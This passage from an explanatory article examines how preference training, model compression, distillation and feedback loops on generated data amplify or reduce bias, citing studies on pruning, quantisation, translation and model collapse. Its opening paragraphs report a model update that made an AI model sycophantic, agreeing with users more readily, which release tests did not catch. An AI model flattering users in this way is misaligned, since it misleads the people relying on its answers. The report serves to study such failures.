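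But the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have played a part. OpenAI did not publish the agreement rate before and after the update, or any test with the rating signal removed.

OpenAI's tests before release had not caught the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive results. A trial that measures whether users like a model tends to miss this kind of fault, because the same preference for agreeable answers affects both the training and the trial.

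### When preference training reduces a bias

Best-of-N reduced sycophancy on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, because the reward favoured accurate answers on 60% to 70% of them. OpenAI's main reward signal apparently had a similar effect before the update. Preference training can therefore reduce a bias in the reference model. In the coffee example, if 30% of people prefer the answer that the reference model gives 70% of the time, training with β = 1 lowers that rate to 50%.

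The covariance formula applies to any feature of an answer, including a character's gender. If *A* is 1 when a story's programmer is a man, the share of men rises when stories about men have a higher average exp(*r*/β) than stories about women. The share can change even if people do not care about gender. If the reference model's stories about women are more detailed and people like detail, training will raise the share of women. If people judge both kinds of story equally good and the rewards have the same spread, the share will not change, even if each story becomes more conventional.

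The effect of preference tuning depends on the contrast between the winning and losing answers, not on the balance of the winners alone. This may help explain why OLMo 7B wrote more about women after it, since the better answers in its data leaned less male than the worse ones. No experiment has tested whether that contrast is large enough to account for the change.

The reference model limits how much preference training can change a bias. If 99% of the programmers in the reference model's outputs are men, a reward that favours women by 0.85 lowers men's share only to 98% at β = 1. A developer who wants a larger change has to weaken the penalty for departing from the reference model, which also strengthens the effect of every other preference in the reward, or first fine-tune the reference model on more varied examples.

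A developer could estimate the direction before training by sampling answers from the reference model, scoring them with the reward model, and comparing the average exp(*r*/β) for stories about men and women. With a small β, a few answers with very high rewards would dominate those averages, so the estimate would need many samples. Training also only approximates the formula. Shapira and colleagues note that limited data, limited model capacity and flaws in the reward that a model learns to exploit could all change the result.

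## Compressed models and models trained on generated data

Developers often make a new model from an old one. They may compress the old model to run faster or on cheaper hardware, or train a new model partly on text or labels that the old one produced. Either step can change a bias even without new data from people.

### Pruning, quantisation and distillation

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. The simplest method removes the smallest weights, while others remove the weights estimated to affect the output least. Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. For example, a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit weight. Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher", usually by matching the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible output.

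Developers judge compression mainly by average performance, which can hide a large drop in performance for a small group. This can happen even though none of these methods is designed to favour a majority group.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, using the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs. They trained 30 ResNet-18 networks at each level of compression to recognise blond hair. Blond women make up 14% of the training pictures and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the rate at which the networks wrongly labelled men as blond rose by 49.5%, compared with 6.3% for women.

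| | Men, unpruned | Men, 95% pruned | Women, unpruned | Women, 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond hair missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

The 49.5% increase amounts to less than half a percentage point because the original rate was very low. Failures to detect blond hair increased more among women, and total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. Pruning did not exaggerate the link between women and blond hair. If the test pictures have the same mix as the training pictures, these rates imply that men's share of the people labelled blond rose from about 5% to 6.5%. The experiment therefore shows that pruning can increase errors unevenly, but it does not show that the labels became more skewed.

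Hooker and colleagues also found 555 pictures whose usual label changed after 30% pruning and 5,057 after 95% pruning. Rare attributes were over-represented among these pictures. The unpruned networks had labelled only about half of them correctly, so compression mainly changed the labels of pictures that were already hard to classify. The damage also depends on the training procedure. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* found that suitably pruned and fine-tuned networks could lose up to 90% of their weights without added bias.

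### Faster translation

Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, also found an uneven loss, and a larger one. They translated sentences such as "That physician is a funny lady!" into Spanish and German, where the word for "physician" has to be masculine or feminine. Each sentence states the person's gender, so the correct form is never ambiguous. The table shows the German results for a transformer sped up by several methods combined.

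| | Original system | Fastest system | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation time | 3,653 seconds | 733 seconds | −80% |
| Overall quality (BLEU score) | 27.2 | 24.7 | −9% |
| Correct gender, person fits the stereotype | 67.7% | 61.0% | −10% |
| Correct gender, person goes against it | 39.7% | 23.3% | −41% |
| Correct gender, women in stereotypically male jobs | 31.6% | 14.8% | −53% |

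In Spanish, overall quality fell by 6%, and accuracy for people who go against gender stereotypes fell by 21%. Some of the lost accuracy came from translations with no clear gender, such as plurals, rather than from translations with the wrong gender.

The individual speed-ups had different effects. Replacing the decoder's selective attention to earlier words with a plain average widened the German accuracy gap between the two kinds of sentence from 28.0 points to 35.5. Storing the weights in 8 bits widened it only to 30.0, and greedy search, which takes the most likely word at each step, narrowed it to 25.8. Choosing the most likely label can increase a skew compared with sampling from the model's probabilities, but here greedy search replaced beam search, which also looks for a highly probable translation.

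Only the 8-bit version was made by compressing a finished model. The changes to attention and to the number of layers required training new networks, so most of this experiment concerns architecture. Renduchintala and colleagues did not count genders in the training translations, so the results show that the accuracy gap grew, but not whether the models amplified bias in the data.

### Compressed language models

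Studies of large language models have variously found that bias increases, decreases or stays the same. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) used questions that don't give enough information to tell which of two people did something. The correct answer is that it cannot be determined, and one of the two wrong answers fits a stereotype. They pruned three models with Wanda, a method that keeps weights that are large or that receive large inputs. The last two columns here are calculated from the rates they report.

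| | Stereotyped answers, unpruned | 50% pruned | 70% pruned | Stereotyped share of answers that name a person, unpruned | The same share, 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 92% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 71% | 55% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 74% | 52% |

At 70% pruning, all three models gave stereotyped answers more often, mainly because they were much less likely to say the answer was unknown. When they named a person, they favoured the stereotype less than before. Random guessing among the three answers would produce 33% stereotyped answers, which is close to Gemma's result.

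Rath and Maliakkal also report that 47% to 59% of previously unbiased questions became biased at this level. They counted a question as biased if a model gave the stereotyped answer even once in five attempts. A model that guessed at random would be counted as biased on 33% of questions if it repeated its first guess every time, and on 87% if it made a new guess each time.

The result for Mistral at 50% pruning is better evidence of increased bias. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 4.37 to 4.52, so the model still worked well. But its stereotyped answers nearly doubled. The other two models hardly changed at 50% pruning.

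The choice of which weights to remove seems to affect how biased a pruned model is. *Less Is More?* (2025), a study of models that summarise opinions, found that the pruning method affected fairness more than the sample text used to decide which weights to keep. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) adds a bias measure to that decision, which reduced the bias from pruning in nine model families with no loss of general performance.

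Quantisation changes many individual answers but has little consistent effect on average bias. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 10 models with 50 quantised versions on 13 tests. On one test, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, although the average score did not change significantly. Answers the original model was uncertain about changed 10% to 20% of the time, while confident answers changed less than 2% of the time on most tests. Small random errors in the weights would produce this pattern, since they can change a close decision in either direction. On average, 4-bit methods significantly changed 9% to 13% of the bias scores, compared with 2% for the 8-bit method. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

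A small average change can also hide opposite changes for different groups. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that one 3-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B became about 6 points more stereotyped in sentences about men and 4 points less stereotyped in sentences about women. On one set of factual questions, compressed models also kept a larger proportion of their correct answers about obscure subjects than about popular ones, contrary to the idea that compression removes rare content first. A second set showed no consistent pattern.

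The choice of test can reverse the conclusion about whether compression increases bias. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that a 3-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B had a bias score of 13.0 on ambiguous questions, up from 3.8 for the original model. But when they compared the probabilities the model assigned to paired sentences, its preference for the stereotyped sentence fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. They attribute that fall to greater uncertainty, not to less bias. The share of toxic text in the model's output also fell, from 88.9% to 52.4%. The 3-bit version of Qwen2.5 14B had the same score on the ambiguous questions as the original.

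Some apparent changes in fairness may reflect a general loss of ability. *UniComp* (2026) suggests that some pruned models did not comply with requests to prefer one social group because they had become worse at following instructions.

### Imitating a teacher

A student model that perfectly copied its teacher's probabilities would also copy any bias in them. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work that broadly fits this expectation, in which biased teachers passed on their biases and unbiased teachers sometimes reduced the student's. In practice, *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that students often disagreed with their teachers on unfamiliar kinds of data. If a developer had only partly removed a teacher's bias, the student could amplify what remained.

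*Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a small student model may concentrate on the most common patterns in the distillation data and learn rare behaviour poorly. The paper does not test this explanation or measure social bias. The effect of distillation may also differ between biases. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) describes an experiment on speech models in which distillation increased gender bias and reduced age bias.

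Some student models learn from text generated by the teacher model instead of from its probabilities. If the teacher always picked the most likely next word, that text can be more skewed than the probabilities.

### How a skew compounds

The same thing can happen repeatedly when model outputs reach the web and developers collect them as training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a case in which people and a model label new pictures, and a developer then trains the next model on everything collected so far.

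Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of hospital staff, 700 labelled "nurse" and 300 "doctor", and nothing in a picture shows which label is right. Each round adds 1,000 pictures. People label 200 in the original proportions, and the current model labels the other 800. If the model samples labels in the proportions of its training data, it labels 560 of its 800 pictures "nurse", and the dataset stays at 70% "nurse". If it always picks the most likely label, it labels all 800 "nurse", and after one round the dataset has 700 + 140 + 800 = 1,640 "nurse" labels among 2,000 pictures, or 82%.

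| Nurses in the dataset | Faithful sampling | Sampling that overshoots by 5 points | Always the likeliest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| After round 1 | 70% | 72% | 82% |
| After round 2 | 70% | 73% | 86% |
| After round 3 | 70% | 74% | 88% |
| In the long run | 70% | 90% | 94% |

In the last column, 100% of the model's own labels are "nurse" from the first round, and the share in the dataset gradually rises toward that level. In the middle column, by contrast, the skew compounds. Each model's labels are only 5 points more skewed than its training data, but the next model learns from data that already include part of that increase.

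Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on this process. Suppose each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model, and no model's outputs differ from its own training data by more than δ. The outputs can then never differ from the original data by more than

δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*.

If a model's outputs are *A* points above the original data, the gap for the next model's training data is *Ak*/(*m* + *k*) points, and that model can add another δ. The gap stops changing when *A* = *Ak*/(*m* + *k*) + δ, and solving for *A* gives the formula above. In the middle column, the limit is 5 × 1,000/200 = 25 points, so the model's labels end up at 95% nurses. The limit stays low with faithful sampling, which keeps δ small, and with labels from people, which reduce the multiplier. The proof assumes that the mix of pictures stays the same throughout.

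### What the feedback experiments found

Taori and Hashimoto first trained a classifier on small pictures, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points. The classifier always chose the most likely label, but it was accurate enough that few pictures were ambiguous. Networks that fit their training labels perfectly can also behave somewhat like samplers. An ambiguous picture may get the label of a similar picture that the network has memorised, so the labels across many such pictures roughly follow the proportions in the data.

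The loop was much less stable on imSitu. For activities in which women were 60% to 80% of the people, women's average share was 70% in the data and 90% in the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds, the share reached 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and 95% when it labelled half. Most of the increase came before any feedback. Activities in which most people were men shifted further towards men in the same way.

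The text experiment fine-tuned GPT-2 for 13 rounds and used the number of quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive writing. The average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per text with a form of random sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, more than the formula had predicted. In the original data, 23% of the text was toxic. The toxic share of the generated text stayed at 14.5% with sampling but fell to 11.5% with beam search, so a feedback loop can also push a trait further below its level in the data.

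Deliberate overfitting made the beam-search model behave more like a sampler and cut its final count of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model's perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599, so overfitting is useful here for testing the theory but impractical as a remedy.

### Growing skew and model collapse

Training on generated data can also cause model collapse, in which successive models gradually lose rare content. This can happen even when the models do not favor majority patterns. Suppose one biography in 1,000 describes a beekeeper, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 biographies as the only training data for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them describes a beekeeper, in which case later models could not learn about beekeepers. If 70% of biographies described nurses, that share would usually change by only a point or two in such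 a round, and would be as likely to fall as to rise.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured bias and general ability in the same experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on human-written biographies of people in 28 professions, then trained it further in rounds, each using a new set of biographies that the model had written. In one version, each biography began with about 30 tokens of human text. In another, the model wrote the whole biography after seeing three human-written examples. The accuracy gap is the typical difference, across professions, between how often the model recognises men's occupations and how often it recognises women's.

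| Training text | Accuracy gap | Score on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Human biographies, first round | 13.2 points | 42.1% |
| Four more rounds of human biographies | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Four rounds with human openings | 20.4 | 33.8% |
| Four rounds written entirely by the model | 13.9 | 26.9% |

With human openings, the gap grew by about 7 points, while general knowledge fell about as much as it did with human text alone. This is good evidence that generated text can widen a gap without causing much extra general damage. After a fifth round, the model's recognition rate was 49 points higher for male attorneys than for female ones, up from 21 points at the start. For nurses, the rate was higher for women, and the difference grew from 9 points to 43.

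When the model wrote the whole text, the gap first rose to 18.8 points and then returned almost to its starting level. By the fifth round, the model did no better than random guessing on general knowledge, so the gap probably shrank because the model was failing for everyone. When Proskurina and colleagues restarted each round from an earlier model, general knowledge declined much less and the gap was still 18.9 points after five rounds. They measured accuracy gaps, not the share of women in each profession, so the experiment does not show whether the generated biographies became more skewed.

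Adding human data to every round can bring back rare content. Proskurina and colleagues cite several studies in which enough human data prevented model collapse or made it less severe. Human data protects less well against a growing skew. In the biographies with human openings, about half the text was human, and the gap still widened. On imSitu, people labelled half the new pictures, and women's share of the predictions still reached 95%. More human labels can limit how far a skew compounds, but they would not have prevented the first model's jump from 70% to 90%, because that model learned only from human labels.
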